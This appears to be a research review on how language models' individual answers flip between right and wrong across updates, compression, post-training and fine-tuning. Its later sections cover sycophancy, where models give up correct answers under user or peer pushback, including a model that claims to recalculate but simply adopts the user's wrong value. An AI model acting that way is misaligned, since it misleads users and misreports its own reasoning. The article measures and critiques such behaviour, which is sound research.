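Cai and colleagues then studied systems that produce a whole structure, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence. They measured negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that are harmful flips. They used it because the negative flip rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, which makes an inaccurate model look worse than an accurate one. When they retrained a grammar parser with a new seed, 3.67% of whole sentences went from right to wrong, compared with 1.55% of individual words. But the new parser got about 36% of whole sentences wrong and about 8%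 of words, so harmful flips made up a larger share of its word errors (19%) than of its sentence errors (10%). When they moved a parser for virtual-assistant commands to a larger language model, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but a quarter of the new model's errors were on commands that the old one had handled correctly.

### Training the new model to keep the old answers

Distillation can reduce harmful flips. It trains a new model to match an existing model's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. Engineers usually use it to train a small model from a large one. Yan and colleagues used it to train a new model to match the old one, and gave matching six times as much weight on training images the old model had classified correctly as on the others. They call this focal distillation.

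The drawback is that the new model may also copy the old one's mistakes. Readers can calculate the rate of helpful flips from the published figures by adding the gain in accuracy to the negative flip rate, which is the rate of harmful flips.

| Update | Training | New accuracy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same small network, new seed | Ordinary | 69.7% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
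| | Focal distillation | 69.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Small network to larger one | Ordinary | 74.2% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| | Focal distillation | 73.5% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Larger network and more training data | Ordinary | 76.2% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| | Focal distillation | 72.1% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The first update offered no accuracy gain to lose, so copying the old network added almost no error. In the second, focal distillation lost about 1.3 helpful flips for every harmful flip it prevented. In the third, it lost more than four, and over a third of the improvement disappeared. Yan and colleagues describe the increase in error as slight, which is accurate for the first two updates but not for the third. Giving extra weight to images that the old network got right, without matching its outputs, was much less effective, reducing harmful flips in the first update only from 6.4% to 5.7%.

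Another way to reduce harmful flips is to use an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Each network makes some mistakes specific to its training run, and averaging cancels many of them, so two ensembles agree more often than two single networks. With 16 small networks in both the old and the new version, Yan and colleagues reduced harmful flips from 6.4% to 1.7%. Flips kept falling as they added networks, even after accuracy had levelled off. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computing as running one, and the old version had to be an ensemble too.

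Neither method is always better. Xie and colleagues compared distillation with a majority vote of five models on their seven language tasks.

| Training | Harmful flips, BERT-base retrained | Harmful flips, upgrade to BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.31% | 4.57% |
| Distillation from the old model | 2.99% | 2.91% |
| Vote of five new models | 1.90% | 3.63% |

Voting worked best when only the random seed changed, and distillation worked best when the underlying model changed too. This fits the explanation that voting removes random variation from training but does not bring a different model closer to the old one. Distillation also raised average accuracy in both columns, unlike in the image experiments.

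A third method mixes the two models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start the new model from the old one, train it on the enlarged dataset and then compute

mixed weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 gives the old one. Values in between mix the two, which can recover many of the old answers while keeping the new accuracy. On virtual-assistant commands, banking queries and news articles, mixing reduced harmful flips by up to a factor of three, and in all but one of the experiments some value of α above zero matched the accuracy of ordinary retraining. The mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original. However, the two models must have the same design, and someone has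 to choose α, since too high a value loses the new model's improvement.

Cai and colleagues instead had the new parser propose several answers and the old parser choose among them. In their tests, this reduced harmful flips more than distillation or ensembles did, but it requires keeping both models running. When an update adds new categories, protecting the old ones can leave the new ones poorly learned, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes.

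### MUSCLE and the 40% reduction

Companies often adapt a general language model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the general model changes, they have to train the adapter again. Echterhoff and colleagues studied how this affects individual answers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 changed accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of the items went from right to wrong (harmful flips), and 10.4% went from wrong to right (helpful flips). Retraining the adapter on Llama 1 would probably have produced some of these flips too, as happened with BERT.

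The MUSCLE method starts from the new adapter and continues training it token by token. The adapter learns to match the new model where it already predicts the correct next token, and the old model where it doesn't. Training needs both the old and new models, but only the new one has to run afterwards.

The paper's main result is a 40% reduction in the rate of harmful flips, from 10.3% to 6.1%, for the Llama update on HellaSwag. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, to 79.5%, so the new model made fewer errors overall. Harmful flips fell from 38% of its errors to 30%, a reduction of about a fifth. Roughly half of the 40% reduction therefore comes from higher accuracy, and the rest from the new model's errors overlapping more with the old model's. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both versions, as an ensemble would.

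The results were weaker for Microsoft's Phi models, where each version was much better than the last. On the two multiple-choice tests, MUSCLE reduced harmful flips by 5% or less in three of the four Phi updates and increased them by 8% in the fourth. On school mathematics, it reduced them by 29% when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5. But when Phi 1.5 replaced Phi 1, MUSCLE lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no harmful flips. Phi 1 could solve only 3% of the problems, so it had few correct answers to preserve. MUSCLE was also not designed for updates that change the token vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

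### Why compressed models keep their score but change their answers

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. The compressed model is meant to behave like the original, so any changed answer is a departure from that goal, even a correction. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantized by six methods with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within two points, but churn, which they call "flips", reached 13.6%. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation at 16, changed almost nothing.

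The gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a four-option question any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer has only about one chance in three of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities the model gives its first and second choices. Compression shifts all the probabilities slightly, which can reverse the order only when the gap is small. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of this model's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

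If the original model had 600 of 1,000 answers right, compression would break 30 of them and change about 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became correct, the model would gain 18 right answers and lose 30, so its score would drop by 1.2 points. For the gains to balance the losses, 57% of the 53 would have to become correct. That is possible if a wrong answer usually changes to the model's second choice and the second choice is often right. Dutta and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer are better than one in three. Even at one in three, the drop in score would be small enough for many developers to ignore.

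The margin also explains why churn is higher on harder tests. The same 4-bit method changed 8–16% of outcomes on MMLU but only 3–6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On school mathematics problems, where one different step can change the final answer, an 8-bit and a 4-bit method each changed between 12% and 30% of outcomes.

Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 score conversations with the compressed models, and the models with more flips scored lower. They recommend flips as a measure that takes little compute and shows how much a compressed model differs from the original. Heavier compression could cause both the flips and the poorer conversations, so this result does not show that the flipped questions predict which conversations go wrong. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) objects that flips still depend on whether answers are right or wrong. A compressed model may become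 much less sure of a correct answer without changing it, and only comparing the probabilities would reveal that.

More recent work measures these flips against noise, as Kübler and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared a model using 8-bit weights with the uncompressed model run on the same requests in a different order. Changing the order should make no difference. The table gives the churn.

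| Test | Requests reordered (two trials) | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3%, 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 6.3%, 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 0.3%, 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.4%, 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 1.4%, 0.8% | 4.5% |

Competition mathematics had the most flips under compression, but changing only the order of the requests produced nearly as many. On MMLU, compression produced about seven times as many flips as reordering, so the effect of compression is clearer there even though mathematics had more flips.

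*Exact on Paper* also repeated the experiment with software that makes each result independent of the other requests. Repeat runs then matched on all 3,380 items, but compression still flipped answers at about the same rate as before. This is probably because rounding the weights disturbs the same finely balanced answers that reordering does.

### What post-training costs a language model

After a language model has learned from a very large body of text, its developers train it further, in stages called post-training, to follow instructions, write code or reason step by step. Researchers have long known that a neural network can lose old abilities when it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, but they have usually measured it by the drop in an average score.

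Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 trained models with the models they started from and counted the answers that flipped between right and wrong. They used 12 public benchmarks covering close to 100 subjects. They call a harmful flip (1→0) forgetting and a helpful flip (0→1) backward transfer. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, so learning about one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

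The table gives some of their totals as shares of all items, corrected for lucky guesses. The last column gives an approximate harm rate, which is the forgetting divided by their estimate of how much the earlier model really knew.

| Training stage | Resulting model | Forgotten | Gained | Forgotten, as a share of earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on one domain | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13% |
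| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% | 20% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% | 7% |
| | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% | 12% |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% | 5% |
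| The same, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4% |
| | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% | 28% |
| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% | 53% |

Larger models generally forgot less. Extra pretraining on code or mathematics brought few gains elsewhere, while instruction tuning and reasoning training brought large gains in mathematics. R1 Distill Llama 8B, for example, gained 35.0% of the mathematics items and lost 3.3%. Instruction-tuned models that received a large amount of reasoning data forgot anywhere from almost nothing to half of what they had known. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained this range, though models trained on a mix of subjects tended to do better than those trained on code alone.

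They conclude that forgetting in widely used models is far milder than the research on continual learning suggests. Most of the earlier papers they list report severe forgetting, but that research often trains a model on one narrow task after another. This may explain the difference, since some of the narrowly trained models in the table lost the most. Instruction tuning still made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lose about one in seven of the answers it used to get right.

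An item can also count as forgotten when the model still has the knowledge. The code models often put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could not find them, and some models answered with a number when the question asked for a letter. The apparent forgetting was much larger when Harmon and colleagues gave code models a plain chat prompt instead of worked examples. Users still lose an answer they cannot find, but better prompting might recover it.

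The gains from a base model to its successor have a similar problem, since some of them may come from a change in prompting. Base models received worked examples, which they need to learn the answer format, and the later models did not. On MMLU, only the later models reasoned step by step before answering. Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model avoid this problem.

Forgetting was often highest in the Culture category, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the items. This category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

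Harmon and colleagues also tried to restore lost answers by mixing the weights of the earlier and later models. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, even a small share of the earlier weights made the later model worse, and OpenThinker3 began repeating words without giving an answer. Mixing helped a third model slightly. The models in Schumann and colleagues' experiments had changed much less, which may be why mixing worked there.

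### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess an item right and later guess it wrong without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of such flips from the two average scores, assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options.

Under this assumption, a guess is wrong (k − 1) times out of k. If the accuracy is a, the share of wrong answers is 1 − a, so the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% wrong and 6.7% right by luck, so it guesses on 26.7% of the items and answers the other 73.3% without guessing.

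For a harmful flip to come from chance, the first answer must be a lucky guess and the second must be wrong. The correction multiplies the two shares:

chance flips = (1 − old accuracy) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the formula from Harmon and colleagues gives a chance term of 6.7% × 30%, or 2% of the items, so 10% raw forgetting would become 8% after the correction. However, when they use this same fall as an example, they say that the 10% becomes about 6%, which implies a chance term of about 4%.

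A more serious problem than the arithmetic is that multiplying the two shares assumes the items a model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it guesses on afterwards. The model guesses on 26.7% of the items before training and, at 70% accuracy, on 40% afterwards. If the two sets are unrelated, they overlap on 26.7% × 40%, or 10.7%, of the items. An item guessed both times goes from right to wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4, which gives the formula's 2%. But a model that could not answer a question before training often cannot answer it afterwards. If the model still guesses on all the items it originally guessed on, the overlap is 26.7% and the chance term is 5%.

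The correction should give zero forgetting when applied to a model that has not changed. If that model guesses afresh each time, chance flips occur on (1 − a) ÷ k of the items in each direction, but the formula subtracts only (1 − a)² ÷ (k − 1).

| Accuracy on four-option questions | Actual chance flips | Formula's estimate | False forgetting left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
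| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The formula works when the model guesses on every item, but otherwise it removes too little false forgetting. The false forgetting can reach 4.7% of items, which is as large as some of the totals Harmon and colleagues report.

Real models sometimes repeat a guess, though, which produces fewer flips than guessing afresh each time. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, changed so little in training that it can serve as a rough check. At its level of accuracy, fresh guessing on four-option questions would leave about 3% false forgetting after the correction, but the study reports 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained. The false forgetting in the other large models is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, although the benchmarks vary in their number of options.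 The assumption of even guessing can also fail. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) notes that its own, related correction requires the guessed items to be balanced between the answers.

The formula subtracts the same amount from harmful and helpful flips, so it cannot change which is larger. The finding that reasoning training usually gained more correct answers than it lost therefore does not depend on the formula. Running the earlier model several times, to see how often its answers change by chance, would give a better estimate of the amount of forgetting than any formula.

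### Small fine-tunes and reinforcement learning

Most organisations that adapt a model train it on far less data than these developers used. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. After training, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, a net change of +0.05 points. Without a repeat run, it is unclear how many of these flips the training caused.

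Their experiment with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is much clearer. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of a Chinese-language task, then measured how many questions from the four unrelated tasks it still answered correctly.

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task | Average change on other tasks | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
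| 0.0000001 | +12.0 points | −0.1 | 97.0% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | 32.9% |

Training noise and run-to-run variation together cannot explain much more than the 3% lost at the lowest learning rate, so most of the losses at higher rates are real. At a rate of 0.000003, the average score on the other tasks fell by only three points, but the model lost 18% of its correct answers. The lowest rate was best for both the new task and the old ones, so there was no trade-off in this case. Each row averages only two training runs, and the gain in the second row varied widely between its two runs.

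Another remedy is replay, which mixes examples of older tasks into the new training data. Cho and colleagues had the original model write these examples, which helps when the original training data is unavailable. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B, ordinary training lowered the average on the unrelated tasks by 4.3 points. Training with replay raised it by 1.1 points and gave almost the same gain on the new task as ordinary training. But when replay examples replaced new examples instead of being added to them, the gain on the medical questions fell from 1.17 points to 0.49.

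Less is known about harmful flips from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to copy. Harmon and colleagues grouped it with ordinary training on examples because the two gave similar results, but individual models varied widely. INTELLECT-2, trained by reinforcement learning, barely changed, while Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct forgot 21.4% of the items, partly because it did not follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. For training on human preferences, they cite a paper that found a loss of about 2% on MMLU. If that is a net figure, the share of answers lost was at least as large.

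The problems that reinforcement learning fixes are fairly predictable. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) examined 18 training runs, mostly by reinforcement learning, on two small mathematics models, with up to 256 attempts at each problem before training and 64 after. Runs by different research groups tended to improve the same problems if they started from the same model, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. The problems that one earlier run had fixed predicted what a new run would fix better than the starting model's success rate or any other measure available before training.

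Duan selected problems that the starting models rarely solved, so the runs had almost no correct answers to lose. Whether independent runs also lose the same correct answers is still unknown. If they do, a developer could use an existing trained version to list the answers most at risk before starting a new run.

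## Does pushback from a user correct a model or mislead it?

A user can change a model's answer simply by objecting to it. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. To test for it, researchers often ask a question, object to the answer whether it is right or wrong, and ask again. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tested ten models this way on seven tasks, and they changed their answers 46% of the time.

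Changing an answer can improve a score, and *Are You Sure?* cites research in which human test-takers typically gained marks by doing so after careful reflection. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and a user objects to every answer. One model changes only 30 answers, all from right to wrong, and ends with 30 right. The other corrects 30 of its 40 errors, keeps its right answers, and ends with 90. Both changed 30% of their answers, so they would look equally sycophantic by flip rate alone. The net change in accuracy, the main measure in *Are You Sure?*, separates these two models, but it does not show helpful and harmful flips that cancel out.

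### Progressive and regressive sycophancy

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) reported helpful flips (wrong to correct) as "progressive" sycophancy and harmful flips (correct to wrong) as "regressive" sycophancy. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, using objections of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to one backed by an invented citation. Progressive changes made up 43.52% of the results and regressive changes 14.66%.

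Of the 15,345 usable responses, 43.52% went from wrong to correct after pushback and 14.66% went from correct to wrong, so pushback seems to correct a model three times as often as it misleads it. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that were corrected, and the harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. The figures above are shares of all responses, so they give only lower bounds on these rates. At least 43.52% of responses started out wrong, so at most 56.48% started out correct, and the harm rate was at least 14.66 ÷ 56.48, or 26%. Likewise, at most 85.34% started out wrong, so the recovery rate was at least 43.52 ÷ 85.34, or 51%.

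The word "progressive" also implies that a correction is a kind of deference, which the test cannot establish. A model that changes a wrong answer after an objection may have checked its work and found the mistake.

### What the wording of the objection adds

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited the wording of SycEval's objections. SycEval had found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics), and attributed the gap to timing. But at the two weaker strengths, only the earlier objection named an alternative answer, while the later one told the model only that it was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a later objection that names an answer, and sampled 20 replies to each question. Their multiple-choice results for two small models follow, with the harm rate measured on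 42 questions and the recovery rate on 40.

| Objection | Qwen2.5-3B harm rate | Qwen2.5-3B recovery rate | Qwen3-4B harm rate | Qwen3-4B recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer, no alternative named | 18.5% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| After the answer, alternative named | 43.5% | 77.8% | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| Before the answer, alternative named | 24.6% | 83.1% | 6.9% | 79.9% |

Naming an answer greatly increased recovery because, in this test, the user names the correct answer whenever the model is wrong, and the model can recover by copying it. When the user named no answer, Qwen2.5-3B fixed only 12% of its errors and lost 18.5% of its correct answers.

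With naming held constant, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons that Gupta and colleagues ran, and the models gave way less when the objection came first. In that case, Qwen2.5-3B lost fewer correct answers and fixed more wrong ones. The first improvement lowers the rate of agreement with the user and the second raises it, so a single rate partly hides both.

The audit found a similar problem with an instruction to answer concisely, which SycEval puts inside the objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved it into the original question, Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of giving way fell by only 5.1 points, but its harm rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8% while its recovery rate barely changed. They recommend that every benchmark report the two rates separately. The audit covered only small, open models, so it can't show how much these problems affected SycEval's figures for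 GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

### Deleting the objection

Zhang's test of 29 models showed that some change their answers when simply asked again, so researchers need a repeat-run baseline to measure what an objection adds. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection, keeping the rest of the text identical, and subtracted one flip rate from the other. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

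Huang and Zhang asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator had acted wrongly in 240 short moral stories. The user then either stated the opposite opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong") or disputed the answer without offering another ("I don't think your answer is right"). The table gives the rise in the flip rate, in percentage points, for four of the models.

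| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

A benchmark of stated opinions would rank GPT-5 mini as far more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and a benchmark of disputes would reverse their order. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two kinds of ranking was −0.01. Noise does not explain the mismatch, because rankings from different wordings of the same kind of pushback agreed well, with correlations of 0.82 among opinions and 0.88 among disputes. The answer format explains part of it. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on the question's wording.

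The choice of questions also affects the score. Pushback moved the models about 40 points more on stories where they gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly than on stories where they always gave the same verdict. A benchmark made up mostly of clear cases will therefore show a low flip rate for a model that changes its verdict easily on hard ones.

These moral verdicts have no answer key, so the flips can't be scored as helpful or harmful. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays, and Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its verdict either. Both models are steady, but the moral stories can't show whether they would also hold on to a mistake.

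### One model recalculates and another gives way

Huang and Zhang tested this with questions that have a known answer. The model follows two counters through many rounds of a simple program and decides whether one of them ends above or below a given number. The user always takes the opposite side, so the user is right exactly when the model is wrong.

A model that checks its work should change its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. The difference between the two is the natural measure, but it needs one adjustment. Regression to the mean pulls answers towards the truth on questions that the model usually gets right, and away from it on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Huang and Zhang therefore calculate the difference separately for the two groups of questions and average the results, so that the pull cancels out:

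truth effect = ½ × (difference on questions usually right + difference on questions usually wrong)

When the user stated a fairly confident opinion, Sonnet 4.6 had differences of +60.7 and +41.4 points, for a truth effect of +51.1. Haiku 4.5 had differences of −26.3 and −6.8, for a truth effect of −16.5, which means it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

The replies suggest that objections prompted Sonnet 4.6 to check its work. Without an objection, 15% of its replies included new calculations. Under most of the objections, between 70% and 91% did, and roughly nine in ten of those reached the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed sides without showing any calculation, and when it showed none, it adopted the user's side 98% of the time. In one conversation, it had the correct answer, said it would recalculate more carefully, and then, without showing any recalculation,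 gave a new, wrong value that matched the user's opinion.

Neither model is simply a checker or a flatterer. When the user asked "Are you sure?", Haiku 4.5's truth effect was +17.5 points. When the user claimed to be certain, Sonnet 4.6 showed its work in only 43% of replies, although it still moved mostly towards the truth. Showing work is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of checking, since a model may check without writing the steps down.

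Showing the working for a wrong answer can also make a model less likely to correct it. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with full calculations, either correct or containing a single slip that led to a wrong result. Under two kinds of dispute, the model abandoned the correct calculation in 6% and 4% of replies and corrected the faulty one in 57% and 38%. It therefore distinguished between correct and faulty calculations, but it corrected the faulty calculation 29 to 41 percentage points less often than the same wrong value given without working. When a model keeps its answer under pushback, the reason may be that the answer came with plausible working.

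### Teaching a model to resist pressure

The obvious remedy for sycophancy is to train a model to stand by its correct answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training also makes a model ignore good evidence.

Ma and colleagues use a two-turn test. If the model's first answer is correct, the user proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. They call a switch to a wrong answer unsupported yielding and measure it as a harm rate under pressure. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the correct answer. They call a correction at this point rational updating and measure it as a recovery rate under evidence. They tested four small open models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about lesser-known subjects (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems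 (AQuA). The table shows results averaged across the four datasets, before any extra training.

| Model | Correct answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers fixed with a reference note | Fixed when the user states the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

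Qwen3-8B gave up far fewer correct answers than the Llama models and accepted evidence only slightly less often, so a model can resist pressure without ignoring evidence. All four models used a note less when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure on EX-FEVER cut yielding by 32.9 points. It also cut correction by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user stated the note as an opinion.

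Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 62.6% of these questions correctly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, users responded to all 626 correct answers with pressure and to all 374 wrong ones with evidence. The training would save about 206 correct answers but lose about 201 corrections, so the final score would barely change. A sycophancy benchmark that tested only the correct answers would show a large improvement. This calculation leaves out the 7.1-point drop in first-answer accuracy that the training also caused.

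Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 it also reduced at least one of the two correction rates. Some of the drops in correction rates were only two or three points, which are hard to tell from noise without repeated training runs. The drops on EX-FEVER and on algebra for the two Llama models were much too large to be noise.

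Training on both goals together worked better. The next table compares yielding with correction from a reference note.

| Model | Both improved | One or both got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA, PopQA, EX-FEVER | AQuA (yielding rose 11.1 points) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA, PopQA | EX-FEVER (correction fell 24.3), AQuA (correction fell 17.7) |
| Gemma-3-4B | TruthfulQA, PopQA, AQuA | EX-FEVER (correction fell 0.5) |
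| Qwen3-8B | EX-FEVER, by less than half a point | TruthfulQA (yielding rose 17.5), PopQA (rose 7.7), AQuA (rose 7.2) |

Joint training kept most of the benefit for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, reducing yielding by 26.4 points and slightly increasing correction. Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training, was the hardest to improve. Even training it solely to resist pressure made it yield more on every dataset.

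Ma and colleagues think the two behaviours are hard to separate because they rely on some of the same parts of the model. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were shared. But they found these neurons by comparing a conversation that had a second message with one that had none. Pressure and evidence both come in a second message, so some of the overlap may come from processing any follow-up. It would have been better to compare against a conversation with a neutral second message.

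The test of rational updating also has a gap, because the reference notes always support the correct answer. A model that believed every note would score perfectly, but a false note would mislead it just as easily. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence.

### Pressure from other models

Developers increasingly have several models answer a question, compare their answers and settle on one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested how peers' answers affect a model's own, using four open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read six simulated peers' answers, which came without reasons, and then answered again. The table shows how often models changed their answers when the peers were split and when they all agreed.

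| Model | Correct answers lost, split peers | Correct answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers fixed, split peers | Wrong answers fixed, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

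Peers who were unanimously wrong raised the harm rate by 47.3 points, while peers who were unanimously correct raised the recovery rate by 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the split group was not neutral. Three of its six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most votes. This keeps the starting harm rate low and the starting recovery rate high, which leaves harm more room to grow. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed a unanimous group about equally often in both directions (95.5% and 98.2%), but relative to the split group, its harm rate rose by 91 points and its recovery rate by 43.

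The other three models did lose correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones, even among the unanimous groups alone. Qu and colleagues offer a reason unrelated to social pressure. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder for it, and a peer's answer letter alone doesn't help it work out the answer.

They also tried two common prompts for careful thinking. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the harm rate under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect and revise after the second answer cut the harm rate to 41.2%, but it also lowered the recovery rate under unanimous correct peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models often went back to their first answers, whether right or wrong. Judged by the harm rate alone, both prompts would have looked like improvements.

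### Tests that start only from correct answers

Many studies measure only how often pushback turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of training, uses SycEval's method but focuses on these regressive changes. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with false medical claims. When the claim came after the model's first answer, the study kept only the trials in which that answer was correct.

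Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example in *Who Flips?*. They had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In a new conversation, a model answered the question and, if it was right, was shown one of these arguments and answered again. When models were shown arguments they had written themselves, the share of correct answers they changed ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1.

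These results show how easily a false argument can dislodge a correct answer. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so Llama-3.1-8B's 97.3% means that the argument did more than make it guess and must have pulled it towards a wrong option. The length of the argument made little difference on average. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7.1 points on average, and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B, although the argument was the same.

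A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect flip rate of 0%. Qwen3.5-35B's low flip rate could therefore mean that it recognises bad arguments or that it ignores all arguments, and only a test with good arguments for correct answers could show which. The study also has no control in which the model simply answers again, so some of the flips may be ordinary instability, which would explain little of a 97.3% flip rate but could explain more of a 17.5% one. The flip rate measures harm under one kind of challenge, and calculating a net change would also require a matching recovery rate.

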